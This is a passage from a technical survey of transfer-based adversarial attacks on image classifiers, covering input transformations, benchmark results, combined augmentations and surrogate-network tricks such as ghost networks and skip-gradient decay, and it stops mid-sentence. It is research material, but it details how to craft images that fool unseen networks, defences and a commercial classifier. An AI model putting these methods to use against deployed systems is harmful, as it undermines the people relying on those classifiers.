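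In spatial invariance diversity (SID), the attacker makes 20 copies of the picture and averages the gradient over them. To make each copy, the attacker cuts the picture into 2 by 2 blocks. Each block has a 0.5 probability of receiving a shrunken version of the entire picture, so that the object appears again in miniature. The attacker either averages the miniature with the block or joins the block's coarse waves to the miniature's fine ones. The attacker then shrinks the whole picture, by 0.5% for the first copy and by 10% for the twentieth, and pads it back to full size at a random position. Random horizontal flips vary the copies further.

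Zhou and colleagues tested it with five standard surrogates, one of them a vision transformer, at a budget of 16 levels. Averaged over the surrogates, with each surrogate's success on itself left out, the rates in percent are:

| Transformation | Unseen standard networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Input diversity | 56.1 | 28.7 |
| Translation smoothing | 44.0 | 29.0 |
| Spectrum simulation | 74.3 | 51.7 |
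| Structure-invariant attack | 82.0 | 54.1 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 81.4 | 57.2 |
| SID | 86.2 | 70.9 |

SID is about 4 points ahead of the structure-invariant attack on standard networks and almost 17 points ahead on adversarially trained ones. Of the method's two halves, putting miniatures into the blocks does more for transfer to standard networks, while moving and shrinking the picture does more against adversarial training. Zhou and colleagues also removed the miniatures and compared the remaining attack with a version of DI that averages the same number of copies. The remaining attack, with its range of sizes, still did better on several targets, which suggests that the gain does not come from averaging alone.

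### Bending the picture

Elastic warping changes distances inside the picture, as if it were printed on rubber and pulled at several points. The best-known attack of this kind is the Deformation-Constrained Warping Attack (DeCoWA). In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues explain that DeCoWA bends the picture within limits to vary its local details, so that the copies imitate how different networks focus on different regions.

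Limits on how a warp can deform an image affect how well the attack transfers. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, a preprint from August 2026, compares unrestricted warps with a change of perspective, as if the camera had moved. A change of perspective has eight adjustable numbers and keeps straight lines straight. A spline warp that moves nine control points has 18, and an elastic warp that moves every pixel separately has far more. The experiments used a ResNet-50 surrogate and tuned the strength of each warp. At its best strength, the elastic warp stayed below a 70% success rate, more than 10 points under the paper's baseline. The paper's explanation is that free warping distorts the object so badly that the gradients become unreliable.

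### Operators and noise

OPS stands for Operator-Perturbation-based Stochastic optimization. Its source is a paper from the CVPR conference of 2025 by Guo, Liu and colleagues, in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space*. The hypothesis space of the title is the set of all functions that turn a picture into class scores. Surrogate and target are two points in it, and the attacker would like to average over the surrogate's neighbours in the hope of covering the target. Nobody can sample such functions directly, so Guo and colleagues make neighbours by putting something in front of the surrogate. One ingredient is an operator $o$, which transforms the picture, and the other is a random perturbation $\delta$, which adds noise to it. The attack combines them:

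$$\bar g=\frac{1}{N_eN_p+1}\Big[\nabla_z L\big(f_w(z),y\big)+\sum_{\delta}\sum_{o}\nabla_z L\big(f_w(o(z+\delta)),y\big)\Big].$$

Here $N_e$ is the number of noise patterns and $N_p$ is the number of operators for each pattern. The basic operators include common training augmentations, the scaling from Lin and colleagues' attack, and the resizing and padding from DI. The attacker also chains up to four of them. The noise reaches between half and three times the perturbation budget, so with a budget of 16 levels it can change a pixel value by up to 48. The attacker adds this noise only when computing the gradient, and the finished adversarial example stays within the budget.

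The theory explains less than its vocabulary suggests, because Guo and colleagues define the distance between two classifiers as the difference between their average losses on ordinary images. Two networks with equal average loss are therefore at distance zero, even if they make quite different mistakes and have unrelated gradients. All accurate classifiers are close to each other by this measure, so the target is near the surrogate almost by definition. Knowing this does not help the attacker choose which nearby classifiers to sample.

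With a ResNet-18 surrogate and seven unseen standard networks, OPS still averages 81.1% in its default setting of five noise patterns and five operators. DeCoWA, the best warping attack, averages 78.9%, the structure-invariant attack 75.9%, and block shuffle and rotation 74.7%. Using thirty noise patterns and thirty operators raises the OPS average to 91.3% and its lead over DeCoWA from about 2 points to about 12, but each step then takes 901 gradient evaluations instead of 26.

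### Do more varied pictures transfer better?

In the structure-invariant paper, Wang and colleagues hypothesize that more diverse copies of a picture should give better transfer, as long as the transformation does not damage the picture's meaning. This would explain much of this history. They had noticed that the transformations with the best results also changed the picture most visibly.

To test this, they measured how far each transformation takes a picture from its original, using learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS), where a higher score means a greater difference. A small network called SqueezeNet processes both pictures, and the score adds up the differences between its internal features at each layer. They averaged the score over 1,000 pictures and compared it with each attack's success rate from ResNet-18 to Inception-v3. Translation had the lowest distance, about 0.25,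 and a success rate of 57.4%. Scaled copies had a distance of 0.48 and a success rate of 79.3%, and Admix had 0.73 and 83.6%. DI's distance was 0.43.

The ordering fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence. The comparison covers only a handful of methods, and they differ in more than variety. DI uses one copy per step, the scaled-copy method uses five and Admix uses fifteen, so averaging increases along with variety. LPIPS also measures how far a copy is from the original, not how much the copies differ from one another, so a single fixed distortion repeated at every step could score high with no variety. Wang and colleagues describe LPIPS as a measure of semantic similarity, and a high score may equally mean that the picture has lost some of its meaning, which the hypothesis rules out.

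Their other experiments, which vary the block-wise attack itself, are more convincing. With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, momentum alone had an average success rate of 59.7% on seven other networks. Using only one of the ten transformations in the blocks gave at least 67.3%, and pairs did better than single ones. All ten together reached 92.1%, and removing any one of them lowered the rate by 1.4 to 3.8 points. Wang and colleagues also applied nine random transformations to the whole picture instead of one to each of nine blocks. This beat momentum alone but did worse than the block-wise version, so transforming blocks separately has an effect of its own.

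Too much variety can also make the attack less successful. Success rose as the grid grew to 3 by 3 blocks, then declined slightly up to 5 by 5. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to noisier gradients, since the gradients of more varied copies agree less. Averaging over more copies counters this noise. The attack did worst with a single copy per step and stopped improving at about 20 copies. A very varied transformation may therefore do little good with only one copy per step.

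Some results don't fit the simple version of the claim. In the same paper, DI transferred better than Admix when the surrogate was a vision transformer, although Admix changes the picture more. In the 2026 preprint, elastic warps did worse than a change of perspective, although they offer far more variety. The warps may have done worse because they destroy the picture's meaning, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. But the same explanation could be given for any failure unless someone measures the loss of meaning separately, for instance by checking how often the surrogate still labels the transformed clean pictures correctly.

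It is also unclear what "meaning" requires. Wang and colleagues argue that it depends on the arrangement of the blocks, since a dog's body belongs between its head and its tail. Block shuffling destroys that arrangement, yet Zhou and colleagues found it about as effective as the structure-invariant attack on standard networks and slightly more effective on adversarially trained ones. Networks seem to recognise objects from rearranged parts well enough for the gradient to remain useful.

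### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers who introduce an attack choose their own baselines, surrogates and targets, but a February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tests the whole family in one framework. It uses a ResNet-50 surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and ten steps of 1.6/255 with momentum. The 1,000 images come from an ImageNet-compatible set and are resized to 224 by 224 pixels.

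Thirteen models then classify the examples. Four are convolutional networks, including the surrogate, and four are vision transformers or close relatives (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The other five are defences. Three of these are an adversarially trained network, the noise remover that won the 2017 contest, and randomized smoothing, which classifies pictures under added random noise so it can guarantee its answer against small changes. The last two clean the picture before classifying it, NRP with a trained purifier and DiffPure with a diffusion model, a type of image generator.

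The published average covers all thirteen models, including the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. The other two columns exclude the surrogate and separate standard networks from defences. All rates are in percent.

| Method | Published average | Seven unseen standard networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | 91.2 | 96.5 | 82.0 |
| L2T (learned combinations) | 76.4 | 85.5 | 59.2 |
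| DeCoWA | 74.4 | 81.8 | 60.5 |
| Block shuffle and rotation | 74.0 | 84.5 | 54.3 |
| STM (mixes in a restyled copy of the picture) | 73.0 | 79.3 | 59.3 |
| Structure-invariant attack | 71.1 | 81.0 | 51.7 |
| Spectrum simulation | 68.7 | 75.6 | 53.1 |
| Diversity-ensemble (averages resized copies) | 68.1 | 76.4 | 50.2 |
| AITL (learned combinations) | 68.1 | 74.8 | 53.6 |
| MFI (adds fine detail from other pictures) | 67.8 | 71.3 | 57.5 |
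| US-MM (even scaling, mixing by multiplication) | 63.9 | 70.7 | 47.2 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 61.1 | 41.7 |
| PAM (blends the picture with chosen base images) | 55.8 | 58.9 | 42.7 |
| Input diversity | 49.6 | 50.9 | 38.1 |
| Scaled copies | 47.9 | 48.5 | 36.5 |
| MaskBlock (hides one block at a time) | 41.8 | 39.9 | 32.8 |
| ATTA (a network trained to undo the attack) | 40.2 | 37.5 | 32.1 |
| LPM (hides regions specific to the surrogate) | 39.7 | 36.7 | 32.1 |
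| Translation smoothing | 38.8 | 31.1 | 37.7 |
| Momentum alone | 38.3 | 34.3 | 31.5 |

Including the surrogate raises the scores of weak methods more than those of strong ones. Without it, momentum alone falls from 38.3% to 33.1%, while OPS falls only from 91.2% to 90.4%, so the gap grows from 53 points to 57. Including it also slightly penalises DeCoWA, which fools the surrogate 92.6% of the time but fools three unseen convolutional networks more often, with a high of 98.7% on VGG-16. A transformation can evidently move the attack so far from its surrogate that other models become easier to fool.

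The defence averages are above zero even for weak attacks. I-FGSM, which has no momentum, scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained network, compared with 7.5% on ViT, probably because the adversarially trained network mislabels many of the pictures before any attack. Apart from OPS, no method in the table exceeds 50.5% on that network. Differences of a few points in the last column may therefore understate the differences in what the attacks themselves achieve.

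The diversity-ensemble does surprisingly well against later transformations. It is little more than DI with several sizes averaged at each step, but it raises DI's average from 49.6% to 68.1%. Seven of the fifteen later transformations in the table, including Admix, score lower, and AITL scores the same. Spectrum simulation, which converts the picture to waves and back, scores 0.6 points higher. Wang and colleagues blame missing baselines, since many papers never compared their method with the diversity-ensemble and some compared theirs only with attacks that do not transform the picture. Beating DI with one copy per step is therefore weak evidence for a new transformation itself.

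The benchmark also provides evidence on the diversity hypothesis. DI does slightly better than scaled copies, the reverse of their order in the Admix paper and by LPIPS distance. The block-wise attacks and DeCoWA rank near the top, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that local changes help more than changes to the whole image. OPS does far better than both by combining ordinary transformations with strong noise and many samples, without any special local transformation. According to Guo and colleagues, OPS aims for diverse gradients rather than diverse inputs, which is a more direct target because the attack averages gradients.

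Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's lead author, also co-wrote Admix, the structure-invariant attack, and block shuffle and rotation. None of the three ranks first, and the common framework makes the comparison fairer than those in the original papers. But the methods use different numbers of copies, so the ranking doesn't compare them at equal compute.

Translation smoothing is the clearest example of a method whose ranking depends on the target models. Compared with momentum alone, it lowers average success on the seven unseen standard networks by 3 points and raises it on the five defences by 6. The losses are largest on some of the transformers, such as Swin, where success falls from 28.1% to 19.0%. Among the defences, success rises from 13.3% to 32.3% against DiffPure, from 17.9% to 25.4% against the noise remover and from 27.4% to 32.5% against randomized smoothing. It rises by only a point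 against the adversarially trained network and falls by 2 against NRP. The three defences with clear gains all add or remove noise. A plausible explanation is that this removes fine speckle more easily than the broad patches a blurred gradient produces.

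## How much do transformations add when they are combined?

Few published attacks use one transformation alone. Lin and colleagues combined their scaled copies with DI and translation smoothing, and later papers used this combination as a baseline. "Combining" can mean any of three procedures, which differ in how much compute they need and how they fail.

### Chaining, averaging and a better optimiser

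Chaining applies one transformation to the output of another. The surrogate receives a single picture altered twice, and the attacker computes

$$\nabla_z L\big(f_w(T_b(T_a(z))),y\big).$$

Averaging gives each transformation its own copy of the original picture and merges only the gradients:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\nabla_z L\big(f_w(T_a(z)),y\big)+\nabla_z L\big(f_w(T_b(z)),y\big)\Big].$$

The attacker can also keep the transformation the same and use its gradient in a better optimiser, for example by adding momentum to DI. Some attacks also add skip gradients, which alter the backward pass through the surrogate.

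If one method makes five copies of a picture and another makes three, chaining them produces 5 × 3 = 15 copies per step. Running them side by side and averaging the results uses only 5 + 3 = 8 copies. Order also matters in a chain. If the attacker turns a picture grey and then pastes in a piece of another photograph, the piece keeps its colours, but if the attacker pastes first, everything turns grey. Each method in a chain adds to the damage to the picture, while methods run side by side alter each copy only once.

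### Why separate gains need not add up

In a hypothetical example, a plain attack pushes every picture towards a wrong label with a strength of 3, and the target mislabels a picture when the push is at least as large as that picture's margin. Ten pictures have margins of 1, 2, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 12, so the plain attack fools two of them. Techniques A and B each add 2 to the push, and either one alone fools six pictures, a gain of 40 percentage points. Together they raise the push to 7 and fool seven pictures, a gain of 50 points rather than the 80 expected from adding their separate gains.

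If the margins are instead 1, 2, 6, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9 and 12, neither technique gains anything alone, but together they again fool seven pictures. Although the pushes add up exactly in both cases, the success rates do not.

*The Ultimate Combo* (Yun, Weingarten and colleagues, 2023) reports one case where two transformations together added less than the sum of their separate gains and another where they added more. The experiments added random cropping and horizontal flipping to a momentum attack on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception as the target, the momentum attack alone succeeded 80.6% of the time. Cropping added 11.7 percentage points and flipping 6.0, but both together added only 13.7. With the two models swapped, the momentum attack alone succeeded 38.2% of the time. Cropping then added 1.4 points and flipping 1.2, while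 both together added 5.3, about twice the sum of the separate gains.

The combined gain from DI and momentum also varies. Their separate gains roughly added up when Xie and colleagues used one surrogate, but with six surrogates the two techniques added about 29 and 30 points alone and only 44 together. DI can add almost nothing when the existing attack is already strong. In *The Scissors Effect*, adding DI to ten existing attacks on a standard surrogate changed success on one target by between −0.6 and +1.9 points.

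### The study of 46 augmentations

Yun and colleagues also ran the broadest test of combinations. They collected 46 augmentations, most of them designed to keep networks from overfitting during training, and sorted them into seven categories: colour changes, region deletion, filters such as blurring and sharpening, picture mixing, style transfer, position changes, and AutoAugment, a trained controller that picks augmentations. Some augmentations, such as JPEG compression, have no usable gradient. For these, the attacker feeds the altered picture to the surrogate but computes the gradient as if the augmentation had left the picture unchanged.

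The study covers 18 networks. Twelve classify ImageNet images, eight with standard training and four with adversarial training. The other six classify CIFAR-10 images and have standard training. The study used 1,000 images from each dataset. The ImageNet attacks mostly used momentum, ten steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

Yun and colleagues first tried ten augmentations chosen to represent the categories. None matched the existing attacks when used alone, so they added each one to the bundle of DI, scaled copies and translation smoothing. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the bundle averaged 81.8% on the other ImageNet networks, and the additions changed that as follows:

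| Added to the bundle | Average success (%) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 87.0 | +5.2 |
| Random changes of hue, contrast, saturation and brightness | 85.9 | +4.1 |
| Random erasing (fills a rectangle with noise) | 84.9 | +3.1 |
| Shuffled colour channels | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| CutOut (blanks a rectangle) | 84.1 | +2.3 |
| Colour noise scaled to the picture's own variation | 83.5 | +1.7 |
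| AutoAugment | 82.9 | +1.1 |
| Sharpening | 80.1 | −1.7 |
| Style transfer (repaints the picture after a Picasso self-portrait) | 73.5 | −8.3 |
| CutMix (pastes in a region of another picture) | 54.0 | −27.8 |

All four colour changes helped, and greyscale, the simplest, helped most. A greyscale copy replaces the red, green and blue values of each pixel with one weighted average $v=\omega_R R+\omega_G G+\omega_B B$, repeated three times. If the surrogate's gradients for the three repeated values are $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_3$, the gradient for the original red value is $\omega_R(g_1+g_2+g_3)$, and the gradients for green and blue are the same sum multiplied by $\omega_G$ and $\omega_B$. With gradients of 3, −1 and 2 and weights of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, the results are 1.2, 2.4 and 0.4. The gradient from a greyscale copy therefore changes all three colours of a pixel in the same direction, making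 it lighter or darker. Greyscale may help because it averages over colours much as translation smoothing averages over neighbouring pixels, though the study does not test this.

CutMix does the most harm. In the study's setting, the pasted region can cover half the picture, but the attack keeps the original label, so part of the gradient concerns an object unrelated to that label.

#### Searching for the best set

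Yun and colleagues tested all 128 combinations of seven techniques: greyscale, CutOut, sharpening, style transfer, AutoAugment, Admix and the bundle, which counted as one technique. They averaged gradients across techniques and chained transformations only inside the bundle. Across the 448 pairs of combinations that differ by exactly one technique, adding that technique usually raised success or left it unchanged, though style transfer and sharpening sometimes lowered it. The best combination contained every technique except style transfer. It included sharpening, even though sharpening had lowered success when added to the bundle alone.

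A genetic search was used to find combinations from the full collection, plus Admix and the bundle. It starts with random combinations, favours those that transfer best, swaps parts between them, and randomly adds or drops techniques. Two generations with a population of 20 had been enough to come within 1% of the best result among the 128 combinations. On the full collection, the same settings produced a set of 33 augmentations.

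The 33 techniques are a good set, but there is little reason to think they are the best. Forty-eight techniques allow about 280 trillion combinations, and a search of this size tests only a few dozen of them. The search also started from combinations that included each technique with 55% probability, or about 26 techniques on average, so the size of the winning set is weak evidence that combining more techniques works better.

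Averaged over all ImageNet surrogates, the success rates in percent were:

| Attack | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Admix with DI and translation smoothing | 79.7 | 78.2 |
| The bundle (DI, scaled copies, translation smoothing) | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| The bundle with variance tuning | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| Noise and patch-dropping with DI and translation smoothing | 85.0 | 65.4 |
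| The bundle with greyscale | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| The 33 augmentations | 92.6 | 91.8 |

Variance tuning changes the optimiser to correct each gradient using gradients at nearby points. It adds less than one percentage point to the bundle on standard targets and about 5 on adversarially trained ones. The figures in the last column look high compared with those in other papers partly because four of the twelve surrogates are adversarially trained. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, the 33 augmentations reach 77.4% on the adversarially trained targets.

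Both searches scored combinations by their success on ImageNet networks that also appear in this table as targets. An attacker who cannot query the target could not tune an attack that way, so results on models outside the search are a fairer test. Against Google's commercial image classifier, the 33 augmentations changed the label 82.1% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the attack with noise and patch-dropping, which ran for 100 steps instead of ten. The 33 augmentations had a much larger lead on CIFAR-10. Against a group of networks trained to have dissimilar gradients, at a budget of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reached 80.0% and the best earlier attack reached 52.6%.

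The larger set of 33 augmentations did worse against NRP, the trained purifier. It reached 55.8%, compared with 65.3% for the best of the 128 combinations and 77.0% for the bundle with variance tuning.

#### When chains destroy the picture

Yun and colleagues also took the best of the 128 combinations and applied its techniques in sequence instead of averaging over them. The success rate of attacks crafted with Inception-v3 as the surrogate fell from 88.9% to 26.1%. They suggest the long sequence ruined the images, since it also reduced the surrogate's accuracy on clean images to 21.0%.

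Combining a few transformations usually strengthens an attack. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* tested combinations using one altered copy of the image per step, and adding transformations generally made the attack stronger. Combining patch dropping with Admix or scaling was an exception. The paper attributes this to the altered image no longer resembling the surrogate's training data, but it used default settings throughout, and milder ones might have avoided the problem.

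### Choosing the operations during the attack

An attacker might try to learn which chains of transformations help and which ruin the picture. In *Learning to Transform Dynamically for Better Adversarial Transferability*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began with a small demonstration on ResNet-18. They allowed one of five operations per step (cropping, rotation, block shuffling, scaling or mixing) and counted how many of nine other networks each adversarial example fooled. On one picture of a dog, shuffling was best for a one-step attack. In two-step attacks, cropping followed by scaling fooled six networks. Among the three-step sequences they present, shuffling, rotating and shuffling again did best, while scaling, shuffling and rotating did worst, although it used three different operations.

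The demonstration shows that a more varied sequence can perform worse than a less varied one, but it relies on a handful of images and on results from the target models, which a real attacker does not have. It also does not scale, because ten steps with five possible operations at each step allow 9,765,625 sequences.

Their method, Learning to Transform (L2T), uses the surrogate's loss as a guide instead. It has a pool of 100 operations, ten kinds with ten settings each, and gives every operation $o$ a probability $p_o$. Each step of the attack runs as follows:

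1. The attacker draws $N$ sequences $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_N$ of $K$ operations each according to the current probabilities. The defaults are $N=10$ and $K=2$.
2. Each sequence transforms its own copy of the picture, one operation after another.
3. The attacker averages the $N$ gradients and makes the usual momentum update.
4. The attacker computes the loss on transformed copies of the updated picture and adjusts the probabilities:

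$$p\leftarrow p+\rho\,\nabla_p\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(\varphi_i)\,L\big(f_w(\varphi_i(z)),y\big),\qquad P(\varphi_i)=\prod_{o\in\varphi_i}p_o.$$

L2T chains operations within each copy, averages over copies, and uses momentum. For a sequence of operations $a$ and $b$, the probability of $a$ rises in proportion to $p_b$ times the loss, so operations become more likely when the loss after applying them is high. A high loss can mean that the attack already works well under those operations or that they have damaged the image, and the update rule does not distinguish the two.

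With ResNet-18 as the surrogate, L2T averages 88.9% on the nine other networks. Block shuffle and rotation, the next-best method in the paper, averages 81.1% with twice as many copies.

It is doubtful how much of this gain comes from learning. Zhu and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.0% for L2T and 52.4% for random choice of operations, with the surrogate included in both averages. But random choice did slightly worse than momentum without any transformation, which scored 54.3%. L2T itself scored only 75.7% with a single copy per step, and the paper does not state how many copies the random version used. L2T also has little to learn from. An attack has ten steps, each with ten sequences of two operations, which makes 200 draws from a pool of 100, so each operation comes up about twice. OPS, which samples its operators without learned preferences, finished well ahead of L2T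 in the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues. Random combination can evidently work if the pool and the number of copies suit it.

Adding operations to the sequence raises the success rate, but the gains are small after the second. With ten copies, success on the nine unseen networks rises from 80.7% with one operation per sequence to 88.9% with two, 90.3% with three and 91.2% with five.

### How many copies are enough?

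Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of copies from 1 to 50. The second column averages the nine unseen networks, and the other two show an easy target and a hard one, all in percent:

| Copies per step | Nine unseen networks | DenseNet-121 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0 | 95.3 | 38.9 |
| 2 | 80.1 | 98.0 | 47.9 |
| 5 | 86.1 | 99.4 | 57.4 |
| 10 | 88.9 | 99.6 | 63.7 |
| 20 | 90.2 | 99.7 | 66.4 |
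| 50 | 91.7 | 99.8 | 69.7 |

Each copy's gradient contains a random part that depends on which transformation the attacker drew. If the draws are independent, averaging divides the random part by the square root of the number of copies. Ten copies leave 32% of it, 20 leave 22% and 50 leave 14%, so the first few extra copies account for most of the reduction. The paper recommends 20, which is also about where the structure-invariant attack stopped improving.

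Part of the levelling-off is a ceiling effect. Attacks on DenseNet-121 had almost no room to improve after five copies, while going from 20 copies to 50 still added more than 3 points on ViT. A number of copies chosen on easy targets may therefore be too small for hard ones.

Yun and colleagues offer a theory of why averaging helps at all. If the surrogate's gradient never exceeds a length $I$, and the attacker averages it over Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to the picture, the averaged gradient changes by at most

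$$I\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{1}{\sigma}$$

per unit of distance. (The paper prints $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, but its integral gives $\sigma$.) Stronger noise thus gives a smoother gradient, which depends less on peculiarities of the surrogate near one particular picture. The bound describes an average over infinitely many copies, so it does not tell an attacker how many to use. It also covers only added noise from a smooth distribution. Yun and colleagues cannot show that all their augmentations meet that condition, although they did measure smoother gradients in practice.

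### Variety or more averaging?

A combination of many techniques usually averages many gradients, so its success could come from either. The best of the 128 combinations uses 30 copies per step and the 33 augmentations use 165, whereas Admix with DI and translation smoothing uses 15. Yun and colleagues separated the two causes by running attacks at matched numbers of copies, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate:

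| Attack | 15 copies | 30 copies | 165 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admix with DI and translation smoothing | 83.4 | 83.1 | 87.9 |
| Best of the 128 combinations | – | 88.9 | – |
| The 33 augmentations | – | 91.9 | 95.1 |

The success rate is 12 points higher with the 33 augmentations and 165 copies than with Admix and 30 copies. Changing the augmentations while keeping the number of copies fixed adds 7.2 to 8.8 points, and adding copies to the same attack adds 3.2 to 4.8. Variety therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain in this comparison. Elsewhere, the study reports an 80.6% success rate for Admix with 15 copies and the same surrogate, so differences of 2 or 3 points are weak evidence.

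If averaging alone explained the Admix row, the first extra copies should help most, but doubling the copies from 15 to 30 changed nothing and the gain came only above 30. More Admix copies can also mean more images to mix in, so even this row may not separate the effect of averaging from that of variety.

Yun and colleagues also repeated their test of adding one technique at a time without letting the number of copies grow. They repeated it only for pairs in which the larger combination had already done at least as well as the smaller one, and success did not fall in any of them. The check confirms that those gains did not depend on extra copies, but it does not cover the cases where adding a technique had lowered success.

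The L2T experiments support the same conclusion. At ten copies per step, a second operation in each sequence adds 8 points without any extra gradient evaluations. Running Admix for 100 steps instead of ten uses ten times as many evaluations and leaves its average at about 71%, while the same change raises L2T's from 89.4% to 94.7%. L2T benefits about as much from extra copies as from extra steps, averaging 92.6% with 50 copies for ten steps and 92.3% with ten copies for 50 steps. These averages include the surrogate.

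Variety only loosely describes what helps, because some techniques add much more than others. Removing scaling from L2T's pool lowered success by 23.5%, while removing mixing or translation lowered it by only 3.1%. In the study by Yun and colleagues, the best of the 128 combinations beat the bundle by 7.1 points with Inception-v3 as the source model, and greyscale alone accounted for 5.2 of those points.

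## How can the surrogate model itself be changed?

Input transformations leave the surrogate unchanged, while other methods change it to very different degrees. Some perturb a trained network while the attack runs, others save many versions of its weights during training, and a few retrain it so that its gradients transfer better. The requirements range from a downloaded network to a full training run.

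### Ghost networks

An attack on several networks at once transfers better than an attack on one, but it requires training each network. *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2018) instead makes substitutes from a single trained network. Each substitute, called a ghost network, is the trained network with small random disturbances inside it. The attacker creates it for an attack step and never trains or stores it.

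For networks without skip connections, the disturbance is dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero. If $x_l$ holds the values entering layer $l$ and $f_l$ is what the layer computes, the ghost network computes

$$x_{l+1}=f_l\Big(\frac{r_l * x_l}{1-\Lambda}\Big),$$

where each entry of $r_l$ is 0 with probability $\Lambda$ and 1 otherwise, and the star multiplies entry by entry. The division keeps the average size of the values the same. For Inception-v4, $\Lambda$ is 0.012, so each value has a 1.2% chance of vanishing and the others grow by about 1.2%. The attacker inserts such dropout into every block of the network. In preliminary tests, merely switching on the dropout layers that the network already had did not improve transfer.

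Residual networks such as ResNet-50 consist of blocks that add their input to the output of a few layers, $x_{l+1}=x_l+F(x_l)$. The path that carries $x_l$ forward unchanged is the skip connection, and $F$ is the residual module. Here the attacker disturbs the skip connection:

$$x_{l+1}=\lambda_l x_l+F(x_l),\qquad \lambda_l\sim U[1-\Lambda,\,1+\Lambda].$$

For ResNet-50, $\Lambda$ is 0.22, so each block multiplies its skipped input by a random factor between 0.78 and 1.22. These factors multiply across blocks. If three successive blocks draw 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, the signal that skips all three arrives 1.19 times as strong as usual. Deeper networks therefore tolerate less disturbance, so $\Lambda$ is 0.16 for ResNet-101 and 0.12 for ResNet-152. Li and colleagues set each value so that the network lost about 10% of its accuracy.

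They tested several ways of using the ghosts, with a perturbation budget of 8 levels and ten steps. These are the success rates, in percent, from a ResNet-50 surrogate to eight unseen networks, three of them adversarially trained:

| Networks under attack | Gradient evaluations per step | I-FGSM | With momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original network | 1 | 16.3 | 29.4 |
| One ghost network throughout | 1 | 8.4 | 17.4 |
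| A new ghost network at each step | 1 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| The same ten ghost networks at every step | 10 | 28.8 | 44.5 |
| Ten new ghost networks at each step | 10 | 35.9 | 50.6 |

A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original, so the gain comes from changing networks during the attack. Using a new ghost network at each step takes no more computation than the original attack and raises the success rate by 7 to 10 percentage points. The gain depends on the surrogate. With Inception-v3, it is only 1 point for I-FGSM and 4 points for the attack with momentum.

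Li and colleagues also compared ghosts with separately trained networks at three gradient evaluations per step. Three independently trained ResNet-50s averaged 33.6% with I-FGSM, while ghosts of one of them averaged 38.3%. Both averages include that network. The comparison somewhat favours the ghosts, because they changed at every step and the trained networks did not. Making ghosts of all three trained networks gave 41.1%, so separate training still helped.

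### The Skip Gradient Method

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Skip Connections Matter*, also make use of skip connections, but they change only the backward pass. Write $z_0$ for the input to three successive blocks, $z_3$ for their output and $f_i$ for the residual modules. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\Big)\Big(1+\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\Big).$$

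In each bracket, the 1 comes from the skip connection and the other term from the residual module. Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path the gradient can take through the three blocks. The Skip Gradient Method multiplies every residual term by a decay factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\Big(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_3}{\partial z_2}\Big)\Big(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial z_1}\Big)\Big(1+\gamma\frac{\partial f_1}{\partial z_0}\Big).$$

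With $\gamma=0.2$, the path that skips all three modules keeps its full weight. A path through one module keeps 0.2 of its usual weight, a path through two keeps 0.04, and a path through all three keeps 0.008.

Scaling the residual term by $\gamma$ can reverse the direction in which a pixel moves. Suppose a block has a single value and its residual term is −1.5. The ordinary bracket is $1-1.5=-0.5$, but with $\gamma=0.5$ it becomes $1-0.75=0.25$. The surrogate's output and loss stay the same, so the attacker no longer follows the true gradient of that loss, but the new direction may work better against other networks.

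The idea came from a small experiment on ResNet-18, in which Wu and colleagues chose whether the gradient went through the skip connection or the residual module at each of the last three blocks. Skipping the last two modules raised success on VGG-19 from 52.5% to 62.1%. They then applied the decay factor throughout each of eight surrogates, with $\gamma=0.5$, a perturbation budget of 16 pixel levels and ten steps, and tested the examples on Inception-v3. Success rose from 22.8% to 36.7% with ResNet-50 and from 36.0% to 65.5% with DenseNet-201, which has many more skip connections, but by only 6 points with ResNet-18.

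The method adds one multiplication per block and no gradient evaluations. It has no effect on a surrogate without skip connections, such as VGG-19, although *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024) extends the idea to a broader definition of skip connections.

Ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method need no training data. Both are test-time techniques, even though neither transforms the image, and Gubri and colleagues group them with input diversity in their 2020 paper.

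Dropping internal values and using the Skip Gradient Method both differ somewhat from choosing different weights. In a fully connected layer, dropping a value has the same effect as setting the weights that multiply it to zero. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at many positions, so no single filter reproduces a pattern of dropped values. The Skip Gradient Method has no equivalent choice of weights, because it changes only the gradient and not the network's outputs.

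### Noise on the weights

The most direct way to vary the weights is to add random noise to them. In the LGV paper, Gubri and colleagues take a trained ResNet-50 with weights $w_0$ and compute the gradient at step $k$ on

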